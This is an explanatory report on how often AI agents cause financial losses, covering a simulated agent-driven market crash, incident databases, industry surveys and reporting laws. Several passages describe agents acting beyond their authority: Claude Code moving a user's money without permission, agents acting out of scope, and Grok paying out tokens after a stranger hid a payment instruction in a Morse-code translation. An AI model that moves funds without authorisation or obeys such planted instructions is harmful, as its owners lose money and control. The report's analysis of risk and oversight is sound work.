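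A stronger objection is that agents may not all act at the same time. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of headline runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into smaller orders also protected the market against 200 agents, but not against 400.

Exchanges already have circuit breakers. The simulation includes limit up-limit down, a US mechanism that keeps a share's price within a band around its five-minute average and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. The fake headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over several minutes, so the average and the band fell along with the price. This result covers only limit up-limit down and doesn't rule out a better design.

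The best reason to doubt that agents could cause a broad crash soon is that they do only a small fraction of trading. Robinhood's customers had traded $1.6 billion through agents in total, which is less than 1% of one day's trading in US stocks. A thinly traded stock is more vulnerable. The simulated market is roughly as thin as the market for such a stock, and the paper finds that crashing a market five times as deep would take about 1,500 agents, equal to roughly 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts.

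Those 1,500 agents would all have to hold about $30,000 each of the same share and make decisions like the same model. The average Robinhood agent customer had traded only about $8,000 in total. A crash in one small company's shares therefore seems possible with today's agents, but agents would have to control far more money to cause a fall across the whole market.

### Human approval and the Bank's other options

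Breeden considers it unrealistic for people to oversee every action, so she says more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes this as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

Human approval could reduce the danger even if people judged the news no better than the agents, because owners would respond at different times and their agents' orders wouldn't all arrive within four minutes. But owners who had to wait would complain if the news was true and the price kept falling. The simulation suggests that a short freeze could have much the same effect without involving owners. When the share's true value fell by 8%, investors whose agents traded freely ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held their shares, because the agents pushed the price too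 low before it recovered.

The Bank is studying the problem through its own simulations. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It is now working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also suggests that central banks could use AI in their own monitoring to generate scenarios for how things might go wrong, possibly with a "digital twin" of the financial system that would simulate how its participants affect one another.

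She also raises the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. This would create a conflict with their owners, because an agent that holds a falling share to protect the market while others sell may leave its owner with a larger loss. Few customers would choose such an agent, so regulators would probably have to require the same behaviour from all agents.

She also suggests a market-wide kill switch, which avoids that conflict because it stops everyone at once. But before using it, regulators would need to distinguish a crash caused by faulty agents from a justified fall in prices. In the simulated headline crash, they would have had about four minutes to do so.

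## What incident databases and surveys can and cannot show

Incident databases and surveys do not yield a usable estimate of how often AI agents lose large sums. Researchers who simulate a market can calculate a crash rate because they know how many runs they made, but nobody has a comparable total for agents in use. A database can establish that a certain kind of loss has happened, and often how. Surveys suggest that many firms have had some trouble with agents. Several widely quoted figures measure something other than the frequency of large losses.

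### How a case gets into a database

An incident database is a public collection of reported AI failures. At the AI Incident Database, anyone can submit a press report, and an editor groups the reports about one event into a numbered incident. Its entry on the Grok wallet relies on two articles, one valuing the tokens at $200,000 and the other at $150,000. According to the entry, the stranger asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code, and the translation was the payment instruction. The four-sentence description uses "reportedly" five times and "allegedly" once, which is appropriate because an editor can know only so much from two articles.

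The OECD's monitor uses software to collect, sort and summarize news stories, without an editor for each case. This lets it cover far more news, but the OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official views.

Both collections start from published reports, so they rarely include a loss that nobody wrote about. The AI Incident Database makes an exception for what it calls variants, which are events with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. It lists these under the first incident, even if they were not reported elsewhere. This keeps the list readable, but makes the number of incidents lower than the number of events. If one software bug made fifty firms' agents pay an invoice twice, the database might show a single incident.

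The number of reports about an incident doesn't indicate its cost either. The database has 28 reports on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, and two on the Grok wallet. It also includes the DAO hack of June 2016, in which a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund run by fixed-rule blockchain code. Anyone adding up the financial losses from AI would have to notice that case and remove it.

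The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system has caused harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. Financial cases can be hard to classify this way. In one case, Claude Code reportedly moved a user's money between two Bitget accounts without permission, but the user may have lost nothing, so the case looks more like a hazard.

Incident databases can't show how much money human verification saves, because they contain many cases in which it was missing or failed and hardly any in which it worked. When a clerk stops a duplicate payment of $4,800, for example, there is no incident for a newspaper to report.

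### A misread request or a misread balance

The OECD's entry on Lobstar Wilde appears to give the wrong cause for the loss. According to the entry, the agent sent away its tokens after "misinterpreting a request for a small donation". The developer, Nik Pash, attributes the loss to a misread balance. His explanation fits better because the agent had bought about as much as the stranger asked for.

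The two explanations call for different fixes. Taking the number of tokens from the purchase record would have prevented the transfer. An owner who believed the OECD's entry might instead switch to a model that understands requests better, or have the agent repeat each request before paying. Neither change would have prevented the transfer, because the agent had understood what the stranger wanted.

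The entry also lists consumers as the affected group, although the tokens belonged to a developer's agent. It includes "market disruption" among the harms, although the token's price rose. It gives the loss as $441,000, several times what a quick sale would have brought in.

The OECD's monitor uses software to summarise the news, so it repeats errors in the reporting, and at least one news site had relied on the agent's own explanation. Anyone who uses the monitor as a source can repeat those errors. Halamish and Tokarev drew on both the OECD and the AI Incident Database for their collection of agent failures.

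### From 7,246 records to 19 financial losses

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data-security software and has an interest in persuading firms that agents are dangerous. They began with 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and judged 344 of them relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system directly damaged a company's live systems with no attacker involved. They classified 19 cases as financial harm, or about one in 380 of the original records.

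Several of the published counts disagree with one another:

| What Halamish and Tokarev counted | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of direct harm without an attacker | 188 | 218, if one adds up the three categories (59 + 22 + 137) |
| Financial harm | 19 in the text | 10 in the chart |
| Deleted data or code | 65 in the text | 69 in the chart |
| Hidden corruption of data | 23 in the text | 29 in the chart |
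| All real-world damage | 137 in the text | 138, if one adds up the chart's bars |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 in the list of categories | 18 in a later passage |

The three categories are failures of access control, exposure of data, and real-world damage. Some cases may belong to two of them, which would explain why the counts add up to 218. Financial harm accounts for 19 cases of real-world damage (14%) in the text but 10 (7%) in the chart. Overlap between categories can't explain this difference, since the text and the chart break down the same group of cases. One set of numbers may come from an earlier round of sorting.

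Halamish and Tokarev sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, followed by manual review. Because most records were irrelevant, even a low error rate could add many false cases. If the model had wrongly kept 1% of the 6,902 records that didn't belong, it would have added 69 false cases, a fifth of the 344. A person reading the selected cases can remove those, but would have to read the rejected records too to find any real losses the model wrongly rejected.

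Some of the classifications are also debatable. Halamish and Tokarev count the AWS outage of December 2025 as damage by an agent, while Amazon blames user error. They include a case in which the retailer Sears exposed customer records through a publicly accessible database, which sounds more like a configuration mistake than an agent's action.

The figure of 19 is also not the number of cases in which somebody lost money. Halamish and Tokarev discuss PocketOS under deletion, although the company and its customers lost working time as a result. Their financial category covers runaway bills, trading agents that lost capital and "market-impact events". They don't list the cases in this category, and they give a dollar figure for only one loss, a $47,000 incident, so readers can't tell whether any of the others exceeded $100,000.

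They report that no agent in the financial cases had a spending limit or a loop breaker. This fits the accounting agent's $50,000 bill, but it would be stronger evidence with a comparison group. If nine in ten agents ran without limits and limits made no difference, there would still be a 14% chance that all 19 cases involved agents without limits, or a 35% chance with 10 cases. The better argument for limits is that a working cap stops the spending once it is reached.

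Halamish and Tokarev also found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a jump starting in December, which they attribute to companies starting to use autonomous coding tools. If nearly all the other 161 cases date from the following six months, the monthly count rose from about 2.5 to 27. But if the number of agents at work also grew elevenfold, each agent was no more likely to cause damage than before. Press interest in such stories probably grew as well. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic cases and undercounts the kinds that leave no trace.

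### Six surveys, from 31% to 98%

A survey can reach losses that never made the news, because people may admit anonymously what their employer wouldn't announce. The difficulty is that the answers depend heavily on the question. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident” in the last year*, reports a figure from the software company ServiceNow. Research by Economist Enterprise that AAP, an Australian news agency, carries puts the share with a "disruptive" incident at 98%. Four other surveys give lower numbers:

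| Sponsor | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrik | More than 800 decision-makers whose organisations run agents | A disruptive incident related to agents | 98% |
| ServiceNow | UK firms | An "agentic security incident" in the past year | 88% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow in the past year | 65% |
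| Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers | An agent breaking company policy in a way that affected the business or customers | 31% (UK: 53%) |

All six sponsors sell software for securing or managing agents. They can get a high number by asking a broad question, without falsifying anything.

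Of the surveys, the one for Token Security mentions financial losses most directly. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, ran it in January 2026. Token Security paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. According to the press release, 65% of respondents had an incident and 35% reported financial losses, but it isn't clear what the 35% is a share of.

In the CSA survey, the 35% reporting financial losses is a share of the organisations that had an incident, as The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* confirms. Those organisations made up 65% of the 418 respondents, so about 23% of all respondents, or roughly 95, reported financial losses. Simko's (2026) article for Token Security, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, first gives the correct base but later states that "one in three enterprises" reports financial losses.

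Simko describes the losses as "direct or indirect financial costs", which would cover both an afternoon that two engineers spent investigating an agent and a $5 million transfer. The published results contain no amounts. According to the same results, every organisation with an incident suffered a material business impact, but the list of impacts includes "incorrect or unintended actions inside business processes", a description that fits almost any agent failure.

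In the same survey, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have a person review riskier actions, while 13% run their agents fully autonomously. The published summary doesn't compare the financial losses of these groups.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a second survey by the alliance, this one paid for by Zenity, found incidents at only 47% of organisations. It appeared five days before the release for Token Security and uses answers from September and November 2025. With random samples of this size, each figure would have a margin of error of just under five percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the 18-point gap between the two surveys. Incidents may have become more common within a few months, different kinds of people may have answered, or the term "autonomous workflow" may have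 led some respondents to count ordinary automation.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) states that 29% of respondents to Cequence's survey reported a measurable impact and 35.6% caught a near miss before it did material harm. Together these make up almost exactly the 65% in the headline. Near misses are hazards under the OECD's distinction, so more than half of the headline figure consists of hazards.

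According to TechInformed, the response option behind the 29% figure combined data exposure with financial, operational and reputational consequences. The report doesn't separate them, so the share of organisations that lost money could be anywhere from zero to 29%.

Dataiku asked about agents breaking policy, which doesn't necessarily cost a company anything. A sales agent that gave one customer an unapproved 10% discount would count. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) compares 53% of British chief information officers with 31% worldwide and infers that Britain has a particular governance problem, but it doesn't give the British sample size. An earlier Dataiku survey, covered by SecurityBrief Asia, had 75 British respondents among 600. If the newer survey also had 75, the margin of error for Britain would be about 11 points, and the British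 figure would still be above the worldwide average.

Even if the difference between the answers is real, it may not reflect a difference between the agents. British executives may notice violations more often or admit them more readily. Only 49% of them could provide a record of what an agent had done, so many of the rest would struggle to say whether an agent had broken a policy.

### EY's average loss of $4.4 million

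EY, the accounting and consulting firm, has published the survey figures with the largest dollar amounts. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Of these companies, 99% reported financial losses from "AI-related risks" and 64% had lost more than $1 million. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* puts the average loss at $4.4 million and multiplies this to get a total of $4.3 billion.

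Agents may account for very little of that money. The risks companies reported most often were breaking AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company that paid lawyers to make a recruitment tool comply with a new law could reasonably report a loss. It is less clear how an executive would estimate the cost of a missed sustainability goal.

The estimates come from the executives, and EY doesn't report checking them against company accounts or give the period they cover. When EY asked the same executives to match five AI risks with the right controls, only 12% got all five right.

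EY calls its average conservative, which suggests that respondents chose from ranges and that EY used low values within them. If so, the average depends on how EY treated the top range. For example, if a tenth of the companies had chosen "more than $10 million", counting each of their losses as $30 million instead of $10 million would raise the average by $2 million. EY also advises companies on AI governance, and its press release links the losses to inadequate controls.

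### Who moved Step Finance's $40 million?

One misattributed theft can distort a loss total more than any survey question. On 31 January 2026, thieves took about $40 million from Step Finance, a company whose software tracks holdings on the Solana blockchain. *AI Agents Expose Critical Crypto Wallet Security Gaps*, an unsigned article on a website about OpenClaw, says attackers exploited the broad permissions of AI agents that automated the company's treasury, and that the agents made the transfers. If that were true, this would be the only known agent incident with a loss above $10 million.

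Step Finance gave another cause. Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* quotes the company's statement that the theft was "a result of our executive team's devices being compromised". *Explained*, an analysis by the blockchain security firm Halborn, also locates the weakness in private keys and the systems for signing transactions. It describes attackers who took control of the wallets, released about 261,854 SOL from staking (a deposit that earns rewards) and transferred the tokens out, which someone who controls a wallet's keys can do without an agent.

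The statement doesn't rule out the involvement of agents, because a thief could use an agent found on a hacked laptop. But the article presents no evidence that this happened, and its figures suggest that it was carelessly compiled. It values the 261,000 SOL at $40 million, while the security company CertiK valued them at $28.9 million, or about $110 each. Step Finance's $40 million total presumably includes other assets. The company recovered about $4.7 million, so its realised loss was around $35 million by its own valuation.

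The article then adds $5 million that criminals took from Coinbase customers using AI-generated impersonations, for a total of $45 million that it attributes to weaknesses in agent infrastructure. In the Coinbase thefts, as the article describes them, AI helped to deceive people. These two cases account for the entire $45 million.

Another loss in the article fits the topic better. A compromised router (a service that passes messages between users and AI models) inserted malicious tool calls and drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. The article doesn't name the client or the service, so the case is hard to check.

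A far larger loss raises the same problem of attribution. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the loss in its headline to the crypto exchange's staff vibe coding, which means letting a model write software with little or no review. The article's summary describes an elaborate scheme by hackers. Both can be true, because unreviewed code can give thieves a way in. But thieves decided to take the money, so this is a theft to which AI may have contributed. Adding the $6 billion to a list of losses caused by agents would outweigh everything else on the list.

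### A count without a denominator

Even a complete database of losses caused by agents could not show how common they are, because nobody publishes the denominator, which is the number of agents or actions among which the losses occurred. If such a database listed 40 losses above $100,000 in 2026, and firms had given 4,000 agents access to that much money, one agent in a hundred would have had such a loss. If firms had given four million agents that access, the rate would be one in 100,000.

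Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closest to providing a figure for calculating how often agents lose money. It found about 8,000 tool calls that appeared irreversible, but these can include emails as well as payments, and the study didn't record how many lost money. The calls are also only a sample, so they don't show how many agents or calls there were in total. Most known incidents happened outside that sample, so dividing them by 8,000 would produce a meaningless number.

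Even a good denominator leaves a lot of uncertainty when losses are rare. Suppose a provider reports that 1,000 agents managed payment accounts for a year and that none lost more than $100,000. If each agent independently has a probability p of such a loss, the chance that all n agents avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

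If 1,000 agents run for a year without a large loss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual rate of large losses is about 3/1,000, or 0.3% per agent. This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A bank that read the result as proof of safety and deployed 20,000 such agents might expect up to 60 large losses a year. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would still expect about 20, and the original 1,000 agents would have had a 37% chance of no large losses in their first year.

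The provider would need about 300,000 agents with no large loss to reduce the upper limit to one in 100,000. One large loss among the 1,000 agents would raise the upper limit to about 0.47%.

The rule also holds only if the provider hears about every loss. If owners report only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. A more serious problem is that agents sharing a model aren't independent. If a new version misreads decimal points in a certain type of invoice, it will make that error in every account that receives such an invoice. A thousand accounts provide little more evidence about this kind of fault than a handful would, and last year's record with the old version provides almost no evidence about it.

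Rare, very large losses also make the average hard to estimate. In another invented example, 9,900 of 10,000 agents lose nothing in a year, 99 lose $1,000 each and one loses $5 million. The average loss is about $510 per agent, but 98% of the total comes from one agent, and without it the average would be about $10.

Suppose a researcher surveys 400 of the owners at random. The sample has a 96% chance of missing the $5 million loss, in which case the researcher estimates an average of about $10. If the sample includes that loss, the estimate is about $12,500. The survey almost never produces an estimate near $510. An insurer that covered 400 such agents for $50 each would collect $20,000 a year and make money in most years, until one claim cost it $5 million.

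### Why firms stay silent

The financial firm in Mandiant's case remains unnamed, which is normal. A company that announces that its agent lost $500,000 tells customers that its controls failed, gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and may show attackers its weaknesses, all for little benefit. If the loss is small compared with the company's revenue, its managers can write it off.

Some firms won't know that an agent caused a loss. In Cequence's survey, 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days. In Token Security's survey, 82% had discovered agents that their security or IT teams hadn't known about. The cost of an agent's mistake may appear in the accounts as an unusually large cloud bill or a dispute with a supplier.

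Founders and individual users are often the ones who publish such losses. Pash and PocketOS's Crane wrote about their own agents, and users of Claude Code complain in a public bug tracker. Cryptocurrency is prominent among the known payment errors partly because anyone can see a transfer on a blockchain, whereas outsiders can't see when a company's agent pays a supplier twice from an ordinary bank account. The number of crypto cases is therefore weak evidence that agents handling crypto make more mistakes, though their transfers are harder to reverse.

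### Which reporting laws would apply

Laws can force companies to report what they would prefer to hide, but most of the relevant ones would miss a loss of six or seven figures:

| Law or rule | Who has to report | Would it cover a $500,000 loss by an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | No, unless the event meets another test, such as causing an injury |
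| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Probably not, for similar reasons |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Perhaps, if it counts as serious harm to property |
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, brokers and other financial firms | Yes, if it also affects a critical service and meets a further test |
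| US rule on computer-security incidents at banks | Banks and their service providers | Only if it seriously disrupts the bank's systems or business |
| SEC rule on cybersecurity incidents | Companies listed in the US | Only if unauthorised activity on its systems caused it and it matters to investors |

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. But both laws are meant for catastrophes, with a $1 billion threshold for property damage. Knight Capital's loss and Citibank's mistaken payment were both smaller, so neither would have met that threshold even if an AI agent had caused it. The duty to report also falls on the model's developer, who may never learn that a customer's agent paid the wrong account.

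The EU AI Act sets no minimum amount for serious harm to property, so a large loss might qualify. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not paying suppliers or trading shares, so the high-risk rules usually wouldn't cover an ordinary payment agent. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether one customer's loss of half a million dollars would count.

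DORA comes closest to capturing losses caused by AI agents because it uses costs above €100,000 as one criterion for a major incident. The incident must also have affected a critical service and met at least one other threshold, such as the number of clients affected or the length of the disruption. If an agent at a European bank paid €400,000 to the wrong supplier while every system kept running, the bank might not have to report it.

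The US rule for banks has a similar gap. It requires banks to give notice within 36 hours of a serious computer-security incident, but a mistaken payment can go through on software that works as designed. Citibank's Revlon payment did, so the rule would probably not have applied to it. Banks also have to report many suspected thefts, including those where somebody manipulated an agent, but the law forbids them to disclose those reports.

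Under most of these rules, firms report to regulators in confidence, so even a correctly reported loss may never reach an incident database. A regulator could get much closer to a loss rate by asking brokers, wallet providers and payment companies how many agent payments took effect without a human check, and how many of those led to a loss above $100,000.
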